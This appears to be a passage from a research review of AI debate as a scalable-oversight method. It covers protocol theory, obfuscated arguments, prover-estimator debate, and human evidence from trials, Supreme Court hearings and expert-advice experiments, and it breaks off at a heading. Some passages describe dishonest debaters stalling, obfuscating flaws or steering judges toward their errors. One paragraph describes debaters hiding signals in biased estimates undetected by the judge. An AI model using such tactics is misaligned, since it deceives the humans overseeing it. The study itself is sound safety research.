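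The team also doubted that AI models could learn to debate well under these rules. Training by self-play aims for an equilibrium, in which neither debater can do better by changing its strategy alone. The researchers suspected that debate with cross-examination has no equilibrium. A debater benefits when its answers match those of its own copies but are unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy of the same model. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates lose unless they choose the same move and cannot agree on one in secret. Any reasoning that leads both teammates to choose rock would also let their opponents predict rock and choose paper.

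Cross-examination might give a dishonest debater new ways to stall or confuse the debate until it ends in a draw. Judges might also reward complete honesty but not small improvements in honesty. A model that began training as a dishonest debater would then get little guidance on how to improve.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) added several more rules. To stop a debater from returning to the same question forever, they made debaters give up part of their score to choose the next subject. If neither debater is willing to do so, the debate ends. They also let debaters argue about which answer the claims as a whole support, because a set of true claims can still be misleading.

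Another rule penalizes overconfidence by scoring each debater on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what turned out to be true. Suppose a certain kind of claim is true 98% of the time, and the honest debater gives it a 98% chance while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge chose whichever estimate was closer, the dishonest debater would win 98 times in 100. Under the logarithmic rule, using base 2, the dishonest debater gains about 3 points relative to the honest one on the 98 true claims but loses about 15 on the two false ones.

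### What perfect debaters could achieve

Irving and colleagues had already used prime numbers to show how far narrowing could go in theory. One debater states how many primes there are in a range and how many are in its lower half, and the other says which half is wrong. The debaters reach a single number after 20 halvings if the range goes up to about a million, and after 40 if it goes up to about a trillion. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and check whether one number is prime.

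To generalize this, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They asked which questions this judge could settle if the debaters played perfectly. Barnes and colleagues extended the analysis to cross-examination.

| Help for the judge | Complexity class | Questions the judge can settle |
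|---|---|---|
| None | P | Those the judge can answer alone in polynomial time |
| One adviser who presents a case once | NP | Those where a correct "yes" has a short proof that the judge can check |
| Two debaters | PSPACE | Those a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took |
| Two debaters who can question copies | NEXP | Those where a correct "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long, which a computer could check in exponential time |

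PSPACE includes the question of who should win a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A beginner can't work this out from the board, but can watch two perfect players finish the game and count the score. NEXP contains all of PSPACE, and computer scientists generally believe it is larger.

The PSPACE result requires the number of rounds to grow with the length of the question. The AI experiments in which extra rounds made little difference don't contradict this, because the debaters in them didn't have to narrow the dispute and could use a later round to repeat an earlier argument.

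Cross-examination lets debate handle computations that involve more data at each step than the judge could ever read. Any description of that data short enough for the judge is ambiguous, so a dishonest debater can reinterpret it later, as with "between 5 and 10". With cross-examination, the opponent can ask copies of the debater about any single digit of the data. The copies don't know where the dispute has led, so their answers may contradict the debater's unless it chose a fixed version of the data in advance. Choosing one in effect commits the debater to an enormous proof without writing it down.

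Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and argue perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes on the last small step. The second result also requires copies that can't communicate. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and do not expect real models to reach all of PSPACE. The theorems show what perfect debaters could prove to such a judge, but not that a particular rule would make a human judge more accurate.

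### Flaws that neither debater can find

The assumption of unlimited computing power mattered in the physics debates. In one, Barnes played both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, because it seemed to allow a perpetual motion machine, but could not find the mistake.

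Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can locate the false step. In a small example, a dishonest debater claims that 10,403 is prime because it has no factors in any of four ranges: 2 to 26, 27 to 51, 52 to 76 and 77 to 101. These ranges are enough to settle the question, because any number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, which here is just under 102. But 10,403 is 101 × 103, so the claim about the last range is false, while the other three are true.

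Anyone can find the false claim with a calculator if the number is small. But for a number with 617 digits, a quick test can show that factors exist, while no publicly known method can find them in a reasonable time. The honest debater then knows that one of the claims is false but has to guess which. If each round splits the remaining range in two, the debater has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row. After a wrong guess, the judge ends up checking a true claim and sides with the dishonest debater.

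In this example, an honest debater might persuade the judge that the argument is suspicious. The physics examples were harder to dismiss. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. To build one, a debater chooses a related claim that is about 50% likely to be true if the conclusion is false, then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the conclusion. Repeating this for each of those two parts spreads the error over many plausible steps.

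A correct argument can look much like an obfuscated one, because it may also need a hundred steps, and a dishonest opponent can say that one of them must be wrong without saying which. If the judge trusts every argument in which nobody has found a flaw, obfuscated arguments will win. But a judge who has even a 1% doubt about each of a hundred steps, and treats the doubts as independent, will give the whole argument only a 37% chance of being right, and so will reject correct arguments too.

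Barnes and Christiano concluded that they had earlier been too optimistic. If the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only their answers to questions in the complexity class MA. These are roughly the questions whose answers have a proof short enough to write out in full, which a computer can check quickly using random numbers. An expert may be rightly confident of much more, because experience and pattern recognition don't always translate into steps a layperson can follow.

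### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater writes out every step of the argument. The opponent either accepts the argument or points to a single step, and the judge checks only that step. Because the opponent can read and check each step, it doesn't have to guess which part of an unwritten argument contains the flaw.

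The method is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. If solving a problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater does work roughly proportional to *T* log *T* and can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, the number of human judgements doesn't increase with the length of the argument. For example, a person might have to check only one disputed passage in a long contract drafted by a model.

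Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the same idea in 2026 to show that a judge can settle a billion-step computation by reading about 33 bits. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the other names a step that is wrong. Naming one step in a billion takes 30 bits, and reading its result and two inputs takes three more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this cross-examination, although it doesn't involve questioning copies.

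Human judgements are less predictable than computer operations. The 2023 paper gives the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One debater excludes a study because of a supposed flaw and predicts that three-quarters of human raters would agree. If the opponent objects, raters look at the study, and the first debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

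The number of ratings depends on how sensitive the final answer is to errors in such predictions. If shifting every prediction by one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by at most one point, the number of ratings doesn't grow with the length of the argument. It is still very large, because the protocol requires predictions to be off by less than 0.2 percentage points, and checking one that precisely takes about 20 million ratings. These numbers were chosen to make the proof work, and a practical version would have to work with far fewer ratings.

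A debater can also misuse this margin of error to pass on information about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can do this by making its estimates slightly too high or too low, without hurting its chances of winning. Each estimate reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The verdict on the original question may still be correct, so measuring the judge's accuracy would not reveal the problem. The paper proposes checking whether a debater's estimates are off in the same direction over several rounds, which limits this kind of signalling but requires more work from the judge.

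The opponent may not always be necessary. Some classic results in computer science show how a weak judge can check a single powerful adviser, but these methods fail for tasks that depend on outside judgements, such as human opinions. The 2023 paper gave this as a reason to use two competing debaters. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends efficient proofs by a single adviser to computations that use such judgements, which weakens the theoretical case for an opponent.

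### Estimating where the flaw might be

Writing everything out works only for arguments that a model can write in full. It also loses the main advantage of narrowing, that debaters could settle a huge argument by expanding a small part of it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the narrowing but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw.

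One debater, the prover, splits its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then chooses one claim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. In the last round, human judgement determines whether the claim is true. If the prover was right about the direction, it gains points in proportion to the estimator's error. Otherwise, it loses points. Earlier rounds are scored similarly, by whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent from one round to the next.

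Suppose neither debater can factor 10,403, and the prover claims that the number has no factors in any of the four ranges. The estimator knows that one of these claims is false but not which, so it gives each a 75% chance of being true. The prover picks a range at random and says that 75% is too low. It gains 0.25 points if the range has no factors, which happens three times in four, and loses 0.75 if the range contains the factor, so on average it gains nothing.

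The prover can gain only if it knows something about the flaw's location that the estimator's probabilities don't reflect. With an obfuscated argument, it doesn't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can always find probabilities that are good enough on average, using computing power comparable to the prover's. However, their bound on the computation the estimator needs grows very quickly with the number of claims per round. One factor in the bound is 4,096 for four claims and about a billion for ten, so each round has to split the argument into only a few parts.

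The same low estimates can defeat a correct argument. Suppose a number is prime, and the prover divides the possible factors into a hundred ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. The estimator can say that exactly one range contains a factor and give each claim a 99% chance of being true. The estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point off on each claim, so the prover gains very little by challenging any of them.

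The prover can therefore win with a correct argument only if it is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the whole. If each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability *ρε* of changing, where *ρ* is a number set in advance. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority verdict has at most a 4% chance of changing. An argument that needs all of its hundred steps to be right has a *ρ* of 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could be enough to overturn it.

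A designer can set *ρ* higher to allow more fragile arguments, but this slows training. With five levels of narrowing, developers would need on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful training signal if *ρ* is 4, and 100,000 if it is 10. These figures leave out constant factors.

If the prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects its case even if the conclusion is correct. The stability requirement therefore causes false rejections, not false acceptances. One suggestion is to use computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims, which often depend on every step being correct, and prover-estimator debate for less exact claims.

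The guarantee concerns what models learn from many debates. The rewards favour a prover that usually answers correctly, but the judge can still be wrong in a particular debate. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused a mistake in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected it, and the definition above is the corrected one.

### Few tests with AI debaters

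Experiments that test narrowing or cross-examination with AI debaters are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. In their 2026 experiments, for example, Carro and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues used ordinary rounds of speeches and did not let debaters question saved copies of their opponents.

The debates of Elasky and colleagues resemble doubly-efficient debate in one way, since the critic can read the whole solution. The theory assumes that an opponent will find the mistake in a written-out argument, but those critics still missed flaws. Writing out an argument may also make it worse, as may have happened in the numbered-steps experiment of Kenton, Janzer and colleagues.

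Testing cross-examination would be fairly simple now that AI models can play both sides. Researchers could run the same debates with and without questions to copies of the debaters, and compare how often the judge is right. They could also count how often copies of the honest debater contradict each other, since cross-examination helps only if copies of dishonest debaters do so more often.

Judges' mistakes could be a bigger problem under these rules than in an ordinary debate. If a judge is right about 95% of narrow claims, an argument with 20 of them will contain, on average, one that the judge gets wrong. A dishonest debater who knows the judge's weaknesses could steer the debate towards that claim, so the judge might be right in far fewer than 95% of debates.

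*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might use debate training as the basis for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to use. The sketch explicitly assumes that human judgement is reliable. It also requires a protocol in which obfuscated arguments can't win, and for this it relied on prover-estimator debate, a new protocol that needs a stability assumption. The theory of that protocol has since been corrected. A developer who wanted to use the safety case now would have to show that the models can find arguments that meet the corrected condition, and that human judges are reliable on the narrow claims they have to decide.

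## Interruptions and questions from the judge

In a live debate, anyone with a question has to interrupt a speaker, so the rules must settle who may do that. They may give an opponent the right to interrupt, the judge the right to ask questions, and a chair the power to grant or withdraw the floor. An AI debater can question a copy of its opponent without interrupting the debate.

An interruption can correct a false claim before the judge has absorbed it, but it can also stop a speaker from finishing an explanation. Most research on the subject records who spoke, who interrupted whom or how satisfied people were. Very few studies check verdicts against a known answer, and nearly all that do are of AI debates.

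### Opponents who break in

In British Parliamentary and World Schools debate, an opponent can stand up during a speech and offer a point of information, which is a question or comment of up to about 15 seconds. Opponents may not do this in the first or last minute of a speech, or during a reply speech. The speaker can accept the point or decline it. Judges generally expect a speaker to accept one or two, and they think less of a speaker who refuses them all.

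The speaker has to decide whether to take a point before hearing it, so they can't accept only the harmless ones. A good point also reaches the judge while the claim it challenges is still fresh, whereas a rebuttal ten minutes later has to start by restating the claim. Since the speaker controls how many points to take, the interruptions use up little of the speech. Tournament results can't show whether any of this makes judges more accurate.

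In court, a lawyer interrupts by objecting, usually to ask the judge to keep something from the jury, such as an irrelevant question or a witness's account of what somebody else said. Objections therefore mostly remove information, which makes verdicts more accurate only if that information would have misled the jury. If the witness answers before the objection, the judge can tell jurors to disregard the answer, but Costabile and Klein's experiment with inadmissible evidence suggests that jurors may not be able to.

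The organisers of US presidential debates have instead made interruptions harder. Donald Trump and Joe Biden talked over each other for much of their first debate in September 2020. For the final debate that October, the organisers muted each candidate's microphone while the other gave a two-minute answer at the start of each topic, then left both microphones on for open discussion. In both 2024 debates, Biden against Trump in June and Kamala Harris against Trump in September, the broadcasters muted each candidate's microphone when it was the other's turn to speak.

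Muting the opponent's microphone lets the audience hear each answer in full, but a false claim then stands until the opponent's next turn, by which time the moderator may have changed the subject. Polls on who won can't show which effect matters more. To find out, researchers could show viewers the same false claims, corrected either immediately or a minute later, and then quiz them on the facts.

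### Questions from jurors

Jurors traditionally listen in silence, but many American courts now let them submit written questions for witnesses. The judge shows each question to the lawyers, who may object, and then decides whether to ask it. Supporters hope this will clear up confusion before the jury deliberates. Critics worry that jurors will start to act like advocates or read too much into the judge's refusal to ask a question.

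The psychologists Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod tested the effects of letting jurors ask questions and take notes in real trials, first in Wisconsin in the 1980s and then in a study of 160 trials across 33 states, published in 1994. They randomly chose which juries could do each, then surveyed the jurors, lawyers and judges. Jurors who could ask questions felt better informed about the evidence, and the harms that critics had predicted did not appear. Note-taking did not distract jurors, but it didn't clearly improve their memory either. Neither procedure had a clear effect on verdicts or on how often the jury agreed with the presiding judge.

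Agreement between judge and jury is the closest these experiments came to measuring accuracy. If judges are usually right, a procedure that makes juries more accurate should make them agree with the judge more often. But the test could easily have missed a small but valuable improvement. Suppose half of the 160 juries could ask questions, and judge and jury normally agree 77% of the time, as in the trials Spencer studied. The agreement rate would have to change by about 13 percentage points before researchers could rule out chance.

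A mock trial by ForsterLee, Horowitz and Bourgeois, also published in 1994, gives more direct evidence on note-taking. Several plaintiffs sued over injuries of differing severity, and jurors who took notes were better at telling the stronger claims from the weaker ones. The experimenters wrote the case, so they knew which claims deserved larger awards.

### Questions from Supreme Court justices

Justices of the US Supreme Court read the written arguments before a hearing, then spend most of the hearing questioning the lawyers. A question can expose a weakness that both sides' written arguments avoided. But it takes time from the lawyer's half hour, and a justice may ask it mainly to make a point to colleagues.

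*The Supreme Court as a Hot Bench* (Welty) cites a 2009 study led by Timothy Johnson, which found that the number of questions per argument had risen from about 80 in the mid-1980s to well over 100, and that the questions had become longer. *The New Oral Argument* (Jacobi and Sag, 2019) examined 55 years of hearings and also found that the justices were speaking and interrupting much more, but it found no increase in questions. The justices were making more comments, in which they stated conclusions and rebutted one another. The two studies may disagree because they count different remarks as questions.

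Jacobi and Sag also found that justices direct more of their questions and comments to the side they end up voting against. That side has less time to present its case, but it learns what worries the justices and can respond. The other side may never hear the objection a justice would have raised against it.

Because all nine justices can ask questions, they also interrupt one another. In *Justice, Interrupted*, Jacobi and Schweers (2017) counted how often somebody cut off a justice in every argument from three annual terms. They chose terms in which the Court had one, two and three women, respectively.

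| Term | Women on the Court | Interruptions of women | Share of all interruptions | Average per woman | Average per man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1 | 10 of 38 | 26.3% | 10 | 3.5 |
| 2002 | 2 | 77 of 170 | 45.3% | 38.5 | 13.3 |
| 2015 | 3 | 141 of 214 | 65.9% | 47 | 12.2 |

In a larger dataset covering 2004 to 2015, women made up 24% of the justices and took just under 25% of the speaking turns, but received 32% of the interruptions. The amount they talked did not explain the difference, and seniority explained little of it.

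Ideology is harder to rule out as an explanation. Conservative justices interrupted liberal ones more than the reverse, and after 2004 all the women in the larger data set were liberals. The moderate conservative Sandra Day O'Connor was still on the Court in 2004, and when Jacobi and Schweers included that year, the effect of gender was no longer statistically significant in some of their models. In 1990, O'Connor received almost three times as many interruptions as the average man, which suggests that ideology isn't the whole explanation, but that comparison rests on only ten interruptions.

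A hearing about university admissions shows how an interruption can suppress information. A lawyer was discussing how many students a policy had affected when Justice Sonia Sotomayor interrupted to ask whether change had to happen overnight. Before she could finish, Justice Antonin Scalia said he wanted to hear the numbers. The lawyer answered Scalia, so the court heard the information Sotomayor had cut off but no answer to her question.

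*Let Me Just Interrupt You*, an analysis of nearly four decades of transcripts, finds that the justices also interrupt female lawyers more often than male ones. The strength of a client's case doesn't depend on the lawyer's gender, so this could make the justices' view of a case less reliable. Both studies measured only who got to speak. They couldn't test the effect on the justices' judgment, because nobody has an independent way to check whether the Court decided a case correctly.

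In October 2019, the Supreme Court began giving each side's lead lawyer two minutes to speak before questions start. Under the guideline, the justices only "generally will not question" a lawyer during this time (CNN, 2019). SCOTUSblog (2019) found that Justice Sotomayor had interrupted two openings early in the term, and called the practice more an aspiration than a rule.

The two minutes without interruption let a lawyer say what the case is about before the justices start asking questions. But the justices may learn little from a prepared summary of arguments they already know. Justice Elena Kagan said that when she watched lawyers trying to fill the time, she thought "we should just do them a favor and interrupt them".

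### Judges who question AI debaters

Khan and colleagues tested whether a judge's questions improve accuracy in AI debates. The debates were about stories that the human judges could not see. In some debates, the judge only read the finished transcript, while in others the judge could comment or ask either debater questions between rounds. Accuracy was the same in both.

The result surprised the researchers, because questions should let judges steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. But the experiment was too small to detect a modest benefit. With roughly 240 verdicts in each format, even a difference of five percentage points could be due to chance.

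In a test where several AI models judged debates on 400 questions about stories, all of them were less accurate when the debates included questions from a judge. GPT-4-Turbo asked all of the judge's questions, so the other models were reading answers to questions they had not chosen. This can't fully explain the drop, because GPT-4-Turbo's own verdicts also became less accurate.

The debaters usually seem to have answered the judge's questions. When Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates that human judges got wrong, they found that the correct debater had failed to address the judge's questions in only 5% of them. A more likely explanation is that the opponent had already raised the important objections. Unlike the judge, the opponent has read the story and knows which passages the other side is avoiding.

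Questions may matter more when there is no opponent. In consultancies, AI judges became more accurate as the number of rounds increased. Khan and colleagues suggest that asking more questions made the judges less inclined to go along with the adviser. But questions were a poor substitute for an opponent. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge could not get the key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. And if no contrary evidence emerged, the judge couldn't tell whether the adviser was hiding it or none existed.

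Debate helped human judges at New York University but not in the 2022 experiments. If questions from the judge make little difference, this may be more because the New York debates were longer and more flexible than because they were interactive. However, the debaters in New York were people, who may respond to a judge's questions better than the AI models of 2023 did.

In preliminary experiments with one of their Qwen models, Elasky and colleagues let judges who could see all the evidence ask questions between rounds. They found no significant effect on accuracy and left questions out of their main experiments to keep the procedure simple. Seeing all the evidence should help a judge ask better questions, so this result suggests that hidden evidence is not the only reason questions fail to help. However, a preliminary test with one model is not enough to establish this.

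A judge can also contribute just by deciding. *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench* (Johnson, Bilgin and Licato, 2026) tested AI advocates on contract questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks with known answers. It compared two-round debates between advocates alone with debates that also had an AI judge. Adding the judge improved accuracy in all three setups. Each setup used a single model for every role, so the improvement came from the judge's role and the extra computation, not from a more capable model. The comparison does not show whether a judge should ask questions, because it tested the effect of having a judge.

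### A chair who controls the floor

When the pandemic closed the Supreme Court's building, the justices heard ten arguments by telephone in May 2020. They couldn't see one another, so they gave up their usual practice of asking questions whenever they wanted. Each lawyer spoke for two minutes, and then the justices asked questions one at a time, starting with Chief Justice John Roberts and then in order of seniority.

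Jacobi, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Oral Argument in the Time of COVID*, compared these telephone hearings with 113 held in person since October 2018. The telephone hearings lasted 85 minutes on average, about 40% longer, but had about two-thirds as many speaking turns per minute. Lawyers averaged 97 words per turn instead of about 65. Justice Clarence Thomas, who had seldom spoken at hearings, began asking questions regularly.

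The new format also made it harder for justices to follow up. In person, a justice can challenge a doubtful answer immediately. By telephone, a justice whose turn had ended could not respond, and the others had to wait for their turns. Jacobi and colleagues argue that this made the hearings worse at bringing out information. But their evidence is mostly about the pattern of conversation, and the Court had picked some of its most important cases for these hearings, which could account for some of the extra length.

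Roberts also took on the job of deciding when each turn ended. Jacobi and colleagues found that he cut off exchanges with female justices more often than those with male justices, and that his conservative colleagues got more time than the liberal ones. So the rule gave every justice a turn but not an equal opportunity, because one person decided how long each turn lasted.

Counting only the justices' words can hide this kind of inequality, and lawyers' answers matter more to a judge trying to learn something. In a case about President Trump's financial records, Justice Samuel Alito spoke 96 words to the first lawyer, about 60% as many as Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg did. But the lawyer spent 338 words answering Alito and 174 answering Ginsburg, and the last answer to Ginsburg was incomplete when Roberts moved on. With questions and answers combined, Alito's exchange was 30% longer than Ginsburg's.

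When the justices returned to the courtroom in October 2021, they combined the two methods, starting with open questioning and then giving each justice a turn. This allows immediate follow-up questions and guarantees quieter justices a chance to speak. Sotomayor has said that after the research on interruptions came out, Roberts also took more care to return to justices who had been cut off. According to a review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss recent work, a 2023 follow-up by Jacobi and Sag found that some patterns had changed and others had not.

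Unequal speaking time is also common in groups without a powerful chair. Jacobi and Schweers report that the political scientists Christopher Karpowitz and Tali Mendelberg found, in *The Silent Sex* (2014), that women took only about a quarter of the speaking time and did not reach an equal share until they made up roughly 80% of a group. In Karpowitz and Mendelberg's experiments, groups of five discussed how to redistribute income. When women were in the minority, they spoke more if the group had to decide unanimously than if a majority was enough. A voting rule can therefore change who speaks, even without limits on speaking time.

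Income redistribution has no correct answer, so these experiments measured participation and influence. Equal time should improve accuracy when quieter members know something the others don't. Suppose five people have 20 minutes to solve a problem, and the quietest has noticed a fact that rules out the answer the group favours. A guaranteed four minutes would give that person a chance to mention it. But if one member has done all the relevant work and needs ten minutes to explain it, the same rule would cut the explanation short.

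### Silencing the weakest speaker

A chair could instead give more time to whoever seems to be arguing best. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) tested an extreme version of this with three AI models that discussed how 20 world events might affect inflation. After the first of two rounds, a fourth model ranked the three speakers. The lowest-ranked speaker had to stay silent in the second round, and the higher-ranked of the other two was more likely to speak first.

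Zargari Marandi ran each protocol 100 times and measured how much the models' forecasts converged between the first round and the second, on a scale from 0 to 1. The protocol that silenced a model scored 0.29 higher than an otherwise similar one that let every model speak, and 0.21 higher than a third, in which the models could see what others had said in the same round. But the models referred to one another's arguments more often under the third protocol. The range of their vocabulary did not differ significantly among the three.

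None of these measures shows whether the forecasts were right. Silencing a speaker can also create apparent agreement without changing anyone's mind. Suppose the three models forecast effects of 1%, 2% and 6%, and the chair silences the third. If the other two repeat their forecasts and the measure counts only last-round forecasts, the variance falls by more than 90%. The group's average also falls from 3% to 1.5%, which is further from the truth if the true effect is 5%.

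The benefit of silencing a speaker therefore depends on how well the chair can identify the weakest one. Zargari Marandi tested the ranking model on only five pairs of comments, each with one comment relevant to the event and one irrelevant, and the model ranked the relevant comment higher every time. Recognising which of three plausible forecasts is wrong is much harder. A chair who can't do it reliably might silence the only speaker with the right answer. The debate is also less necessary if the chair can already tell which forecast is wrong.

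## Penalties for false statements and evidence the judge can check

A chair can decide who speaks but cannot make them tell the truth. Two other kinds of rule deal with lying directly. One penalizes false statements, as perjury law does, and the other lets someone check a debater's claims before the judge relies on them.

If advisers face no penalty for false statements and the judge can't check what they say, the judge may learn nothing. Economists call such statements "cheap talk". Suppose two advisers know whether the right answer is A or B. One gains if the judge is right and the other gains if the judge is wrong, but the judge doesn't know which is which. The first tells the truth and the second names the other answer, so the judge always hears one vote for A and one for B. In theory, the judge should ignore them both. Trusting them only when they agree doesn't help, because the second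 adviser can disagree every time.

### Two experts and a mathematics test

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) tested this prediction in *Nothing But the Truth?* on 324 people taking undergraduate classes. The subjects had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to each problem from the SAT, an American university entrance test. They won 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave a problem blank at no cost.

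A control group worked alone. In the other groups, the experimenters picked two subjects at random before each problem and showed them the correct answer. Each of these "experts" then recommended an answer. One earned 50 cents for every subject who got the problem right and lost 50 cents for every subject who got it wrong. The other's payments were the reverse. Everyone knew about this arrangement, but not which expert was which.

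The researchers then added penalties, checks or an exchange of reasons. The penalties applied to every false statement. In the checking conditions, the researchers replaced false statements with the correct answer before the subjects heard them, either every time or half the time, depending on a die roll. In some of these conditions, they also fined an expert whose lie was caught.

The table shows the changes estimated by the researchers' statistical models. Changes in truthfulness are relative to competition alone, and changes in the other two columns are relative to the control group. "n.s." marks changes that chance could explain.

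| Condition | Truthful statements (points) | Correct answers (points) | Earnings per problem (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition alone | – | +27 | +6 (n.s.) |
| $15 penalty | +44 | +56 | +29 |
| $5 penalty | +45 | +50 | +25 |
| $1 penalty | +41 | +51 | +23 |
| Always checked | +22 (n.s.) | +54 | +24 |
| Always checked, $1 fine | +46 | +58 | +30 |
| Always checked, $2 fine | Always truthful | +60 | +34 |
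| Checked half the time | +5 (n.s.) | +23 | +1 (n.s.) |
| Checked half the time, $1 fine | +41 | +46 | +19 |
| Checked half the time, $2 fine | +35 | +40 | +13 |
| Reasons, free | −11 (n.s.) | +44 | +13 |
| Reasons, $1 each | −5 (n.s.) | +43 | +15 |

The figures imply that a typical control subject answered about 40% of problems correctly, counting blanks as failures. Earnings are a better guide to judge accuracy, because a judge has to reach a verdict and can't leave a blank. If subjects had tossed a coin instead of leaving blanks, each extra cent per problem would mean one more correct verdict in 100.

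By that measure, competition alone raised accuracy by about six points, and chance could just about explain the gain. The larger rise in correct answers came partly from subjects leaving fewer blanks, which also produced more wrong answers. The paper's abstract says that competition by itself helped, but its results are more mixed. (The paper's own figure for competition alone is 14 points, which leaves out problems where both experts told the truth. The 27 points in the table follow from the regression that includes them.)

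### Why agreement and small penalties worked

Competition helped mainly when both experts told the truth. Subjects were 37 percentage points more likely to be right in those cases than when the experts disagreed. The subjects seem to have assumed that matching answers were true, and this assumption was nearly always correct because both experts lied about the same problem only twice.

This worked only because some experts who stood to gain from lying told the truth anyway. They may have disliked lying, or expected nobody to listen. A model trained to win would probably learn to always disagree, and debaters who must defend opposite answers can't agree on the answer.

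The success of small penalties is more surprising. With 11 listeners, the usual number, the opposed expert could gain at most $11 by lying, which would turn a loss of $5.50 into a win of $5.50. A $15 penalty therefore makes lying unprofitable, but a $1 penalty should deter only an expert who expects to fool very few listeners.

In practice, a lie was worth much less than $11. The other expert usually told the truth, so a lie made the experts disagree, and subjects had to rely on their own math. Subjects earned about 25 cents less per problem when the experts disagreed than when both told the truth. Across 11 subjects, a lie was worth about $2.75, so a $5 penalty already outweighed the average gain.

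A $1 penalty did not, so something else must have contributed. Boudreau and McCubbins point out that an expert who thinks a problem is easy has little reason to pay for a lie that will fool few people. The penalty may also have reminded subjects that lying was wrong. The experiment also doesn't establish that the three penalties were equally effective. The estimated effect of the $1 penalty on truthfulness could be from 15 to 67 points, and subjects gave significantly more correct answers under the $15 penalty than under the $5 one.

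Checks without a fine did little to make experts honest, since a caught liar lost nothing. Subjects still benefited when the experimenters checked every statement, because they heard only correct answers. But checking half the time raised earnings by just one cent. Subjects could have done much better by trusting the experts whenever the experts agreed with each other. If checking makes the experts' answers match on half the problems, a subject who would be right 60% of the time alone should be right about 80% of the time. Instead, subjects gave nearly as many extra wrong answers as extra right ones.

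### Why reasons helped

In two conditions, the experts could give reasons and respond to each other's, up to three times each, or stay silent. They wrote their own reasons or chose from a list of correct and incorrect ones, and in one condition they paid $1 for each reason. The subjects then read a transcript.

The opposed experts lied every time, so the recommendations always conflicted. But accuracy still rose by 13 to 15 points, because a subject can check a reason without knowing who gave it. Suppose the problem is 3*x* + 6 = 21, and the possible answers are 5 and 9. One expert says to subtract 6 and then divide by 3, which gives 5. The other says to add 6 first, which gives 9. A subject who couldn't solve the equation alone can substitute both numbers and see that only 5 works.

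This is the experiment's best support for debate as a way to find the truth, since it needed neither an honest opponent nor an official who knew the answer. But the listener has to be able to follow the reason.

### Weaker listeners and harder problems

Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, used the same experiments to ask who benefited. They divided subjects at the median SAT mathematics score and called a problem hard if fewer than half of the control group solved it.

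More skilled subjects earned 7 cents more per problem than less skilled ones in the control group, and 12 cents more with competition alone. The gap was between zero and 4 cents under the three penalties. When subjects exchanged reasons, it was 7 cents if reasons were free and 11 cents if they cost $1, at least as large as in the control group. The researchers conclude that exchanging reasons also closed the gap, because these differences were not statistically significant. But the estimates were less precise, so the experiment can't show that reasons helped less skilled listeners catch up.

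The results for hard problems are more informative.

| Condition | Easy problems (cents earned) | Hard problems (cents earned) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 29 | 2 |
| Competition alone | 25 | 13 |
| $15 penalty | 53 | 40 |
| $5 penalty | 50 | 34 |
| $1 penalty | 44 | 36 |
| Always checked | 45 | 38 |
| Always checked, $1 fine | 53 | 42 |
| Always checked, $2 fine | 55 | 53 |
| Checked half the time | 50 | −9 |
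| Checked half the time, $1 fine | 35 | 43 |
| Checked half the time, $2 fine | 45 | 14 |
| Reasons, free | 45 | 12 |
| Reasons, $1 each | 41 | 12 |

These are model estimates, which is why a few exceed the 50-cent maximum. Letting the experts give reasons raised earnings well above those from competition alone on easy problems, but not on hard ones. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the explanations were too hard to follow, or that the experts accused each other of lying. Penalties and full checking still worked on hard problems, because listeners who trust the experts don't have to understand the mathematics.

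When half the statements were checked but there was no fine, subjects got about 41% of hard problems right, counting blanks as coin tosses, compared with 52% for the control group, who worked alone. Subjects may have trusted unchecked statements too much. But each condition used only some of the problems, and the estimates are erratic. For example, with half the statements checked, a $1 fine seems to have worked far better on hard problems than a $2 fine.

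### Checking quotations

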